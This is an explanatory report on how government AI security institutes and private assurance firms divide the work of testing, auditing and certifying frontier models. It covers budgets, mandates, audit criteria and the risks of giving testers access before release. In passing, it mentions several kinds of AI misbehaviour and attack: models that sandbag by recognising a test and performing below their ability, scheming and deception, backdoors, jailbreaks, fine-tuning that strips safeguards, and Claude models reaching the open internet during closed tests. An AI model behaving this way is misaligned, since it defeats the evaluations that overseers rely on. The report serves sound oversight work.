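# Government AI security institutes and their division of labour with private assurance providers

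## What AI security institutes and private assurance providers do

An AI security institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks to security and safety. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both work mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. They depend on the goodwill of developers, the companies that train and release those models.

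Private firms and non-profits do overlapping work, testing models, auditing developers and certifying AI systems. The industry calls this assurance, which means measuring, checking and communicating whether people can trust an AI system or its developer in specified respects. An assurance provider is a firm or non-profit that does any of this work and is separate from the developer.

### The basic terms

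Suppose a developer has finished training a model and suspects that it could help people break into computer networks.

An evaluation tests what a model can or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might build a copy of a company network with known flaws, give the model a goal and some hacking tools, and record how much of the break-in it completes alone. They might then pose as a student or a security consultant and see whether the model hands over attack code it should refuse to provide. Testing done before a model's public release is called pre-deployment testing. Something close to this happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company judged too dangerous to release. AISI got access and within a week published an evaluation warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to an opinion article from CEPA, a transatlantic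 policy think tank.

A test result that suggests a model is safe is harder to interpret than one that suggests it is dangerous. A model that fails to break into a computer system may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find its best performance. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning, because a model can reach an answer by brute force, or fail because the question was faulty.

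Suppose the developer then promises to block requests for working attack code and to let only a few named employees use the version without safeguards. An audit uses evidence to check a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. Here the auditor would want access logs, interviews with staff and a sample of conversations that the filter let through, and might rerun some of the evaluations. If the criteria are weak, a developer can pass an audit even though its model is dangerous. It can also fail with a harmless model if it has broken its own rules.

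Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible for what, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. The American audit firm Schellman certified Anthropic to this standard in January 2025. A bank considering the suspect model would learn from such a certificate that the developer has a process for handling risk, but not whether the model can break into the bank's computer systems.

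Accreditation gives the bank a reason to trust the certifier. It is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits British certifiers.

### The institutes since Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first major summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where it turned a temporary taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute hired senior people from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and CEPA credits these hires with winning the companies' trust. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and crime, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

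The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it has no separate legal existence. It lists its tasks as testing leading systems before release, informing British and allied policymakers, and researching solutions, including through more than £15 million in grants to outsiders. DSIT states in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, has access agreements with the major developers and employs over 100 technical staff.

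AISI cannot order a company or another part of government to do anything, but its leaders have close links elsewhere in government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became AISI's interim director.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift in focus towards the potential of commercial AI, with safety testing to continue. In a statement issued by the department, Lutnick was blunter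 about the previous approach: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

CAISI got its latest name, CAISSI, when President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change that had little to do with testing. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page sets out the order. CAISSI is the official name, and AISI used it for its counterpart in an October 2026 post. Documents from before that autumn use CAISI for the same body.

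NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. Its mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This role fits awkwardly with testing, because reporting problems with its own country's products makes a tester more credible but doesn't do the same for a trade advocate.

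CAISSI is still formally under NIST, but it is less clear who directs it from day to day. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in while Commerce looked for a permanent replacement. There was still no permanent director in November. By then, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's officials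 to report informally to the White House.

All of this comes from unnamed officials. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being near the president could bring a small, obscure office prominence and money. The administration had already stopped the centre in June from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, though it still publishes other work. In November NIST opened a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

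Without a statute, a Commerce Secretary can rewrite the centre's mandate by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Money, staff and powers

AISI has a much larger budget than the other institute. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a sum meant "to maintain current operations". The budget therefore falls by about 9 percent in cash terms and then stays flat, while models are likely to become harder to test.

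CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer puts the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan.

Funding may increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million, up from $11.0 million. IFP estimates that a minimal centre, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, needs $26 million a year, which the request would cover. A centre able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. IFP wants a bigger centre, so its estimates deserve some caution, but it published the staffing assumptions behind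 them.

The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024 within the European Commission, is a regulator as well as a tester. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, so there is little record of their use. The office also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

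Elsewhere governments mostly attached a new institute to something they already had:

- Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024.
- Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024.
- South Korea opened one in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute but leaves enforcement to the science ministry.
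- Canada launched its institute in the same month, within the industry department, with research run partly through the non-profit CIFAR.
- France created INESIA in early 2025 as a federation of existing bodies, among them the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory, with no legal personality of its own.
- Australia announced an institute in November 2025, to start work in 2026.

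These governments, along with the UK, the US, the EU and Kenya, belong to an international network of institutes, founded in 2024. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have since set up institutes.

| Institute | Legal status | Latest budget and staff | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Directorate of a ministry (DSIT) | £60m for 2026/27; over 100 technical staff | No |
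| US: CAISSI | Centre under NIST, in the Commerce Department; no statute of its own | About $15m for fiscal 2026, including a loan; less than a third of AISI's staff | No |
| EU: AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | Paid from EU funds; more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists | Yes: documents, access for evaluation, changes to a model, withdrawal from the market, fines |
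| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Part of the federal industry department | C$50m over five years from 2024 | No |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Part of the federal industry department | A$29.9m announced in 2025 | No |

The budgets in the table are not quite comparable, because AISI's includes grants to outside researchers and the AI Office spends much of its effort on legal work that the other institutes do not do.

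### The private side

Developers can also turn to private assurance providers. The British government counted 524 companies supplying AI assurance in 2024 and issued a roadmap for the trade in 2025. The providers that matter for frontier models fall roughly into four kinds, which differ in who pays them.

**Specialist evaluators** study particular dangerous abilities or tendencies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tests how far models can act on their own over long tasks, including whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and scheming, in which a model hides its actions while pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo was first funded by philanthropic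 grants and has also done paid work for developers.

Commercial firms build tests too. In October 2026, Scale, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, an AI developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, which makes it harder to regard Scale as independent of the companies whose models it measures.

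**Security testers** attack models and the systems around them as a criminal or hostile state would. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, runs simulated break-ins for OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan holds public contests with prizes for getting models to break their rules, and AISI has co-sponsored one. Venture capitalists and customers fund this work, and the customers are often the models' developers. In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million from investors, more than five times CAISSI's annual budget.

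**Audit and certification firms** came to AI from accounting, information security and product safety. They include Schellman, the British standards body BSI and the four big accountancy networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The organisation being examined normally pays them. They are strongest in records, controls and management systems. A cyber evaluation like the one in the example above needs quite different staff.

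**Designers of audit regimes** propose how AI audits should work but do not conduct them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works out what an audit of a frontier developer should cover, how much access the auditor needs and how sure the auditor can be of the result. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Fathom, another American non-profit, promotes a scheme in which governments would license private bodies to verify AI systems. Philanthropy pays for most of this work. AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch from donors including Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that has also supported Apollo and is the main funder of Transformer. Employees of frontier developers also donated, as individuals.

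CEPA notes that government institutes have national security information that AI developers lack. Private evaluators cannot buy this information, which can help testers set more realistic tests by showing them what real attackers are trying to do. Private evaluators specialise more narrowly, and some have years of practice at testing for a single kind of risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA he doubted that any one outside evaluator could set global standards.

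## Deciding which checks government should run itself

One good reason for a government to test a model itself is that the test requires secret intelligence, but most checks on a frontier model don't require it. For example, an auditor can establish whether a developer followed its own safety policy without knowing anything about foreign hackers. Governments therefore have to decide for each check whether to run it themselves, and seven criteria matter most.

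### The criteria

The simplest reason for government to run a check itself is that the check requires classified knowledge, which private evaluators cannot buy. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, testers have to know where real attempts go wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from its first year of testing, says that working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. In June, according to CEPA, the US added a classified benchmarking process to the Commerce Department's evaluations.

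Leaked test results can cause harm. A terrorist could use a list of prompts that get past a model's biological safeguards, and a thief could use an audit of a developer's defences to find a way in. Testers also have to keep their questions secret, because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill being tested.

A tester's mistake can harm the buyer who relied on it or people outside the transaction. If a bank buys an unreliable chatbot on a tester's word, the bank loses money and finds another tester. But if a tester wrongly clears a model that helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have dealt with the developer or the tester. Economists call this an externality, and it leaves both the developer and any tester it pays without enough reason to get the answer right.

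The choice also depends on how hard it is to verify an evaluator's work. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a multiple-choice benchmark in an afternoon and catch a careless evaluator, but nobody will repeat a month of conversations between a model and a team of virologists. If a supervisor would have to redo most of a test to know whether a private firm did it properly, the government saves little by outsourcing it.

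The number of AI systems, however, is a reason to leave some checks to private firms. A few companies release frontier models, but thousands build products on them, and no institute could inspect every hiring tool. Private firms also have an advantage in speed, since they can usually hire faster and pay more. Some specialist skills are scarce in government, but it can hire or train specialists over a few years, so the shortage is a weaker reason to outsource a check than the number of systems.

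These criteria often conflict on a single check. For example, a good test of hacking ability needs both government secrets and people who work at private security firms.

### Nine industries and three steps

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at how industries with a longer history of auditing had settled such conflicts. They compared nine oversight regimes, eight American and one European, and recorded who developed the rules and methods, who collected the evidence and who judged it in each.

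They then rated each industry low, medium or high on up to seven factors, using publicly available figures as proxies. For example, they estimated potential harm from Britain's National Risk Register and the rarity of the skills from salaries. The other factors were uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information, public attention, and how far a few firms dominate the market. The table gives each industry's average, counting low as 1 and high as 3.

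| What auditors check | Average score | What the public body does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three jobs |
| Safety of civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three, with some outside help in collecting evidence |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three, with more outside help |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three, though outsiders collect much of the evidence |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two of the three |
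| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Helps develop the rules |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | Helps develop the rules |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Helps develop the rules |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Helps develop the rules |

Public bodies do more of the auditing where the scores are higher. The pattern is tidy, but it rests on nine cases and some odd stand-ins, such as the number of Google News results as a measure of public attention. The paper acknowledges that its cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and that it describes who audits what without measuring whether the audits work.

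Under one proposal for AI, who chooses the auditor depends on "criticality", which covers the severity and uncertainty of the harm, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying the developer's claims. Where criticality is high, a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. A developer should pick its own auditor only when people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure.

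The next step is to ask who can run the check efficiently, meaning who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them without much waste. In the United States, private parties do most of the testing of radio devices, because the devices are too numerous and varied for the communications regulator to test each one, and a faulty device does limited harm.

The last step is to choose the kind of auditor that suits the audit. A public body is the most independent, since the developer neither picks nor pays it, but it grows slowly. A private firm that the developer selects can expand quickly but may be lenient because it wants the developer's next contract. A private firm that the government appoints depends less on the developer, but tendering takes time and the staff may need security clearances. The developer's own staff know the model best but are the least independent.

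Stein and colleagues say government should run the frontier AI tests that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information and need more access than an ordinary user has. Such tests are white-box if the testers can examine a model's internal workings, and grey-box if their access falls between that and an ordinary user's. Officials might run them in a team with appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

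Under the proposal, a private market would handle most other work under public supervision. Governance audits, which examine how a developer manages risk, mostly involve reading documents, and auditors have done similar work in other industries for years. Security audits also draw on an established profession. Black-box tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Standard tests of this kind, such as benchmarks, reveal little that is sensitive, and competition between private testers might improve them. The public body would accredit the auditors, set quality standards and penalise bad work.

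The advice on security is the weakest part. The paper describes security information as sensitive and makes an exception for "certain kinds of security audits" without saying which. An audit of how well a developer guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, seems an obvious candidate. Depth of access is also an imperfect guide to danger. A biologist may be able to draw hazardous instructions out of a model through an ordinary chat window, and the results of that black-box test are as sensitive as any.

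The claim that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public staff comes from comparing regulators' headcounts with the revenue of the industries they oversee. Stein and colleagues count about 1,820 people doing auditing work at the US Federal Aviation Administration for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars. The US Food and Drug Administration has 6.5 per billion for medical devices. Stein and colleagues put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024, so these ratios imply about 720 and 160 people. The ratio for credit ratings, where private parties do most of the auditing, implies about five.

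Revenue is a poor measure of how much testing is needed, as the paper partly accepts, because AI companies' sales can multiply without adding any models to test. The paper also reports estimates from 11 experts at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits of how much work each kind of audit takes. They estimated that within one to three years, if the risks proved critical, expert adversarial testing of one model would need 10 to 100 people for a month. Examining a developer's quality management system would need one to three people for two to eight weeks. AISI, with over 100 technical staff, could run several adversarial tests at once if each needed 10 people, and about one if each needed 100.

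### When the FAA delegated to Boeing

Aviation ranks second in the table, and the FAA takes part in every stage of auditing an aircraft. But it also authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the design of the 737 MAX. The plane had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

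The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the delegated employees enough independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the company. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of the delegated employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA.

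Under Stein and colleagues' classification, these employees are internal auditors, the least independent kind. The crashes are therefore weak evidence against independent testers of AI. They are much stronger evidence that a supervisor has to understand the technical work it delegates, which requires many of the people it would need to do the work itself.

The rules were also at fault. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, notes that both Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with regulations. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models. A government inspector using the same guidance might well have passed the plane.

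Delegation has gone better for a more routine check. Each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA took away Boeing's power to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX and 787. ch-aviation dates this to the two crashes, while Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links it to 2024, when a panel blew out of a jet in mid-air. In September 2025 the FAA gave part of the power back, and it and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production.

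Over the next eight months, the FAA saw comparable production quality whether it or Boeing signed the certificates, and in July it restored Boeing's full power to sign them (FAA, 2026). The alternating weeks made this close to an experiment, although Boeing knew inspectors were watching and the FAA was judging its own arrangement. The FAA kept more control over design. Before approving the MAX-7, a new variant, in August, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other novel or safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

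This supports starting with criticality. Government can reasonably delegate the inspection of a long run of near-identical planes, but not the approval of a new flight-control system. A frontier model is more like the new system because each release may have new capabilities, and testers are still working out how to measure them.

### Rival views of an institute's job

People who accept all of these criteria still disagree about what an institute is for.

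Governments have reasons beyond secrecy to test models themselves. They learn what models can do before the public does, can track changes from one model to the next, and don't have to depend on what private testers choose to pass on. Stein and colleagues note that oil companies kept climate research to themselves and that financial auditors withheld information in the Enron scandal. Testing also gives an institute staff who can tell a good private audit from a bad one. The main danger is that an administration can silence its own testers, as the US government did with CAISSI's model assessments.

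Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't want to rely entirely on governments for the expertise, capacity and agility that auditing requires. They also think that testing individual models misses a lot, because a developer can cause harm through a model it uses only internally, or through poor security or bad decisions. Auditors therefore need to examine the whole company and keep examining it as it changes, which takes a larger and more varied workforce than any institute has.

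The paper proposes private auditors under a non-profit overseer, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the US was considering a watchdog for top AI models along the lines of Finra, which regulates American brokers. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could win audit business under such a scheme, including Apollo and the product-testing company UL Solutions. The overseer would also need to understand the technology better than the FAA understood MCAS.

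The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, would make AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, not a regulator. AISI would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety tools and methods, and support assessments by others. Under a stricter version of this proposal, institutes would stop testing new releases and work only on methods. Better methods would improve everyone's tests, whereas testing another release produces results about a single model that its developer may replace within months. AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, which suggests that the lack of good methods is the main limit on testing. But AISI has improved its methods by using them on new models, and an institute that stopped doing so could soon be writing standards for systems it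 had never worked with.

Companies and customers could also arrange assurance without government involvement or new laws. An insurer that has to pay for an AI failure has a strong reason to check carefully, and a hospital can refuse to buy a model that no outsider has examined. Stein and colleagues note that telecoms companies and American power-grid operators have shared information and sped up standards where it was profitable. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also presents assurance as a way to build confidence in AI systems so that people will adopt them. These arrangements work well for harms that fall on the buyer, but they do little for the victims of a pandemic, who have no contract with the companies involved. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want insurers to help drive demand for assurance, ask governments to settle quickly whether insurers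 may exclude AI risks from their policies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI can no longer take early access to models for granted, after the White House asked American developers in September to hold new ones back from it. They want AISI to anchor the British assurance market, mainly in two ways. AISI would keep developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, to lower new firms' costs. It would also help define what a firm must be able to do before it assesses AI for critical national infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service could then certify firms that qualify, giving the government a list of suppliers and the firms a selling point with private customers.

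Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the role goes beyond AISI's remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen that remit. They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, though they expect that less emphasis on testing before release would free up some time. A large cut in that testing would do more harm than good, because tests for biological and cyber risks are the work that private firms are least able to take over. Inspect supports AISI's own testing, but procurement rules are separate work that another body could lead. IAPS's *Assuring Growth*, an earlier plan for building up the British market, proposed a group drawn from several departments to guide assurance policy.

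### An illustration: eight checks on one model

The scores below are invented to show how the criteria work together. Each check on a frontier model gets 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high) on each criterion. The total is the sum of the scores for secrets, leaks, harm to outsiders and the difficulty of checking the checker, minus the scores for the number of systems, the need for speed and the amount of skill in private hands. Checks with a total above zero go to the institute, and the rest go to a private provider under public supervision.

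| Check | Secrets | Leaks | Harm to outsiders | Hard to verify | Number | Speed | Private skill | Total | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Institute |
| Cyber capability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Institute |
| Protection against theft | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Institute |
| Deception and sabotage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Institute |
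| Safety-framework compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Private |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | Private |
| Bias in hiring use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | Private |
| Standard benchmarks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | Private |

The institute should check protection against theft itself, contrary to Stein and colleagues' general advice on security audits. A leaked report would help thieves, and a stolen model could harm people with no connection to its developer. Private testers should look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A leak would be dangerous here too, but many firms are good at finding jailbreaks, and a supervisor can confirm one in minutes by trying it.

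The checks in the middle of the table move between the institute and private providers when a government changes its priorities. If it doubles the weight on harm to outsiders, the score for safety-framework compliance rises from 0 to 1 and the score for resistance to jailbreaks rises from −1 to 1, so the institute runs six of the eight checks. If it doubles the weight on private skill instead, the score for deception and sabotage drops from 2 to 0, and that check goes to a specialist such as Apollo. Tripling that weight also moves cyber capability and protection against theft to private providers, leaving the institute with only biological uplift. Doubling the weight on secrets moves no checks, because the institute already runs every check that needs them.

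Adding up scores in this way lets convenience offset danger. Stein and colleagues avoid this by considering criticality before efficiency. Under that approach, a government would probably want at least to appoint the jailbreak testers itself.

Staff numbers may limit which checks government can run, whatever the weights. Suppose the tests for biological uplift, cyber capability and deception each take 10 to 100 people a month per model, the range that the experts gave for adversarial testing. Testing a dozen models a year would then occupy 30 to 300 people full time, not counting checks on protection against theft. An institute with too few people would have to hand some checks to private providers, and on these scores it should start with deception and sabotage.

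## Getting access to models before release

Before a model is released, only its developer has it, so the developer usually decides how much the government institute or private firm chosen to test it can see. After release, the testers can use the model as any customer does.

### What a developer can share

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses three levels of access. Level one is black-box access with basic documentation. Level two, grey-box access, adds some of the information behind the model's answers, such as its full written reasoning, and lets testers train the model further. Level three, white-box access, gives testers everything, including the weights and the training data.

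An institute testing whether an unreleased model could break into a bank's network can send it ordinary queries and read the answers. If the model produces working attack code, the testers learn that it has the skill and that its safeguards failed. They learn much less from a refusal, because a model can refuse a task it is able to do. Queries therefore suit tests of safeguards better than tests of ability. The main risk of using queries is that testers find a jailbreak and the method leaks.

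Giving testers a version of the model without safeguards largely removes the ambiguity over whether it fails a task because it lacks the skill or because its safeguards stop it. If this version fails after a serious attempt, the model probably lacks the skill, and a criminal who later gets round the safeguards won't find it either. However, anyone who steals the testers' password gets a model that refuses almost nothing.

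Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning. The full text can reveal that a model failed because a tool crashed, or that it recognised the exercise as a test and performed below its ability. But the text is an incomplete record of what the model computes, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't rule out deception. Rivals also want the full text because they can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models through mass automated queries.

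Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples. The institute could fine-tune the model on hacking exercises to estimate what a determined attacker could do with it and how quickly fine-tuning removes its safeguards. An intruder with the same access could remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor. Unlike a jailbreak, which doesn't alter the model, these changes last and affect everyone who later uses the altered copy.

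Internal documents include the developer's own test results, its reasons for the safeguards' design, and its list of expected threats. Testers can use these to compare results and look for dangers that nobody has tested for. The documents are weak evidence of safety by themselves, since the developer wrote them. Documents on training methods would also help a competitor build a similar model.

Testers who have the weights can examine the model's internal calculations, which may expose knowledge or aims that don't appear in its answers, although researchers can still interpret only some of what they find. Testing before release typically uses a checkpoint, a snapshot taken during development, and the developer may keep changing the model afterwards. Testers can compare weights to confirm that the released model is the one they examined.

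Stolen weights are very hard to recover. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

A RUSI taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 to work out which kinds of access carry which dangers. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts in all, from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society, and had drafts reviewed in early 2026. Their Access–Risk Matrix pairs eight kinds of access with eight security risks. They rate a pairing high if the access is a primary means of attack, medium if it helps an attacker substantially, and low if it contributes little or indirectly.

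The table gives their ratings for five of the risks. A dash marks a pairing that they considered not applicable.

| Kind of access | Level | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leak | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | 1–2 | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | 2–3 | High | – | Medium | High | – |
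| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | 2–3 | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | 1–2 | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | 2–3 | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | 1–2 | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Connected tools and systems | 1–2 | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | 2–3 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

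In Hurel and colleagues' ratings, the ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access. They name queries and evaluation data as the least risky kinds overall, but ordinary queries still get a high rating for jailbreaks, so a developer can't treat black-box testers as harmless. Access to settings is the only kind with no high ratings, though they don't name it among the least risky.

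The ratings are expert judgements, which the report describes as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the report's real-world examples come from outside model evaluation, and the LLaMA leak is the closest to it. Google supported the project, and developers took part in the workshops. Developers have an interest in portraying access as dangerous, though evaluators with the opposite interest also took part.

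The matrix also covers less than a government would need. It deals with private evaluators of closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, and leaves out government regulators. It rates the risks of access but not the benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether a test is worth the risk. It also focuses on what people might do with a model and leaves out what the model might do itself. A tester who fails to isolate a computer properly can cause harm even if nobody steals the model. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

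Hurel and colleagues match each risk with controls. To prevent theft, a developer can keep the weights in a sealed environment where testers can work but can't copy anything out, and log what they do. Passwords that expire automatically keep access from outlasting the test. Evaluators should ask only for the access the check requires. The testers in the bank example might need a version of the model without safeguards and access to its full reasoning, but they don't need the training data.

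Logging creates a problem for government testers in particular, who have to keep their questions secret from developers. If they work inside the developer's environment, the logs kept to protect the model also show the developer their questions. An institute can avoid this by running the model on its own secure computers, but then the developer has to trust the institute with the model's weights.

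### Agreements, an American framework and a European law

The British and American institutes got most of their access through voluntary agreements. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee expressed "major concern" that the British institute (AISI) could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The government still chose not to compel the companies. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

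In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which the US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, would receive access to major new models before and after release.

These agreements give private evaluators no rights. Quartz reported that, according to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June 2026, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic chose to let the outside organisations take part, and could have excluded them without breaking any promise to either government.

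The American testing framework came out of an executive order of 2 June 2026, which asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release. The White House finished the framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary set of cybersecurity assessments that measure how well frontier models can attack computer systems. Little else was public at first. The official who confirmed its completion gave no details of its contents, and the White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Private evaluators could not tell from this whether they would have any part in the tests. The focus on hacking suggests that a developer could take part fully without anyone testing its model for biological risks.

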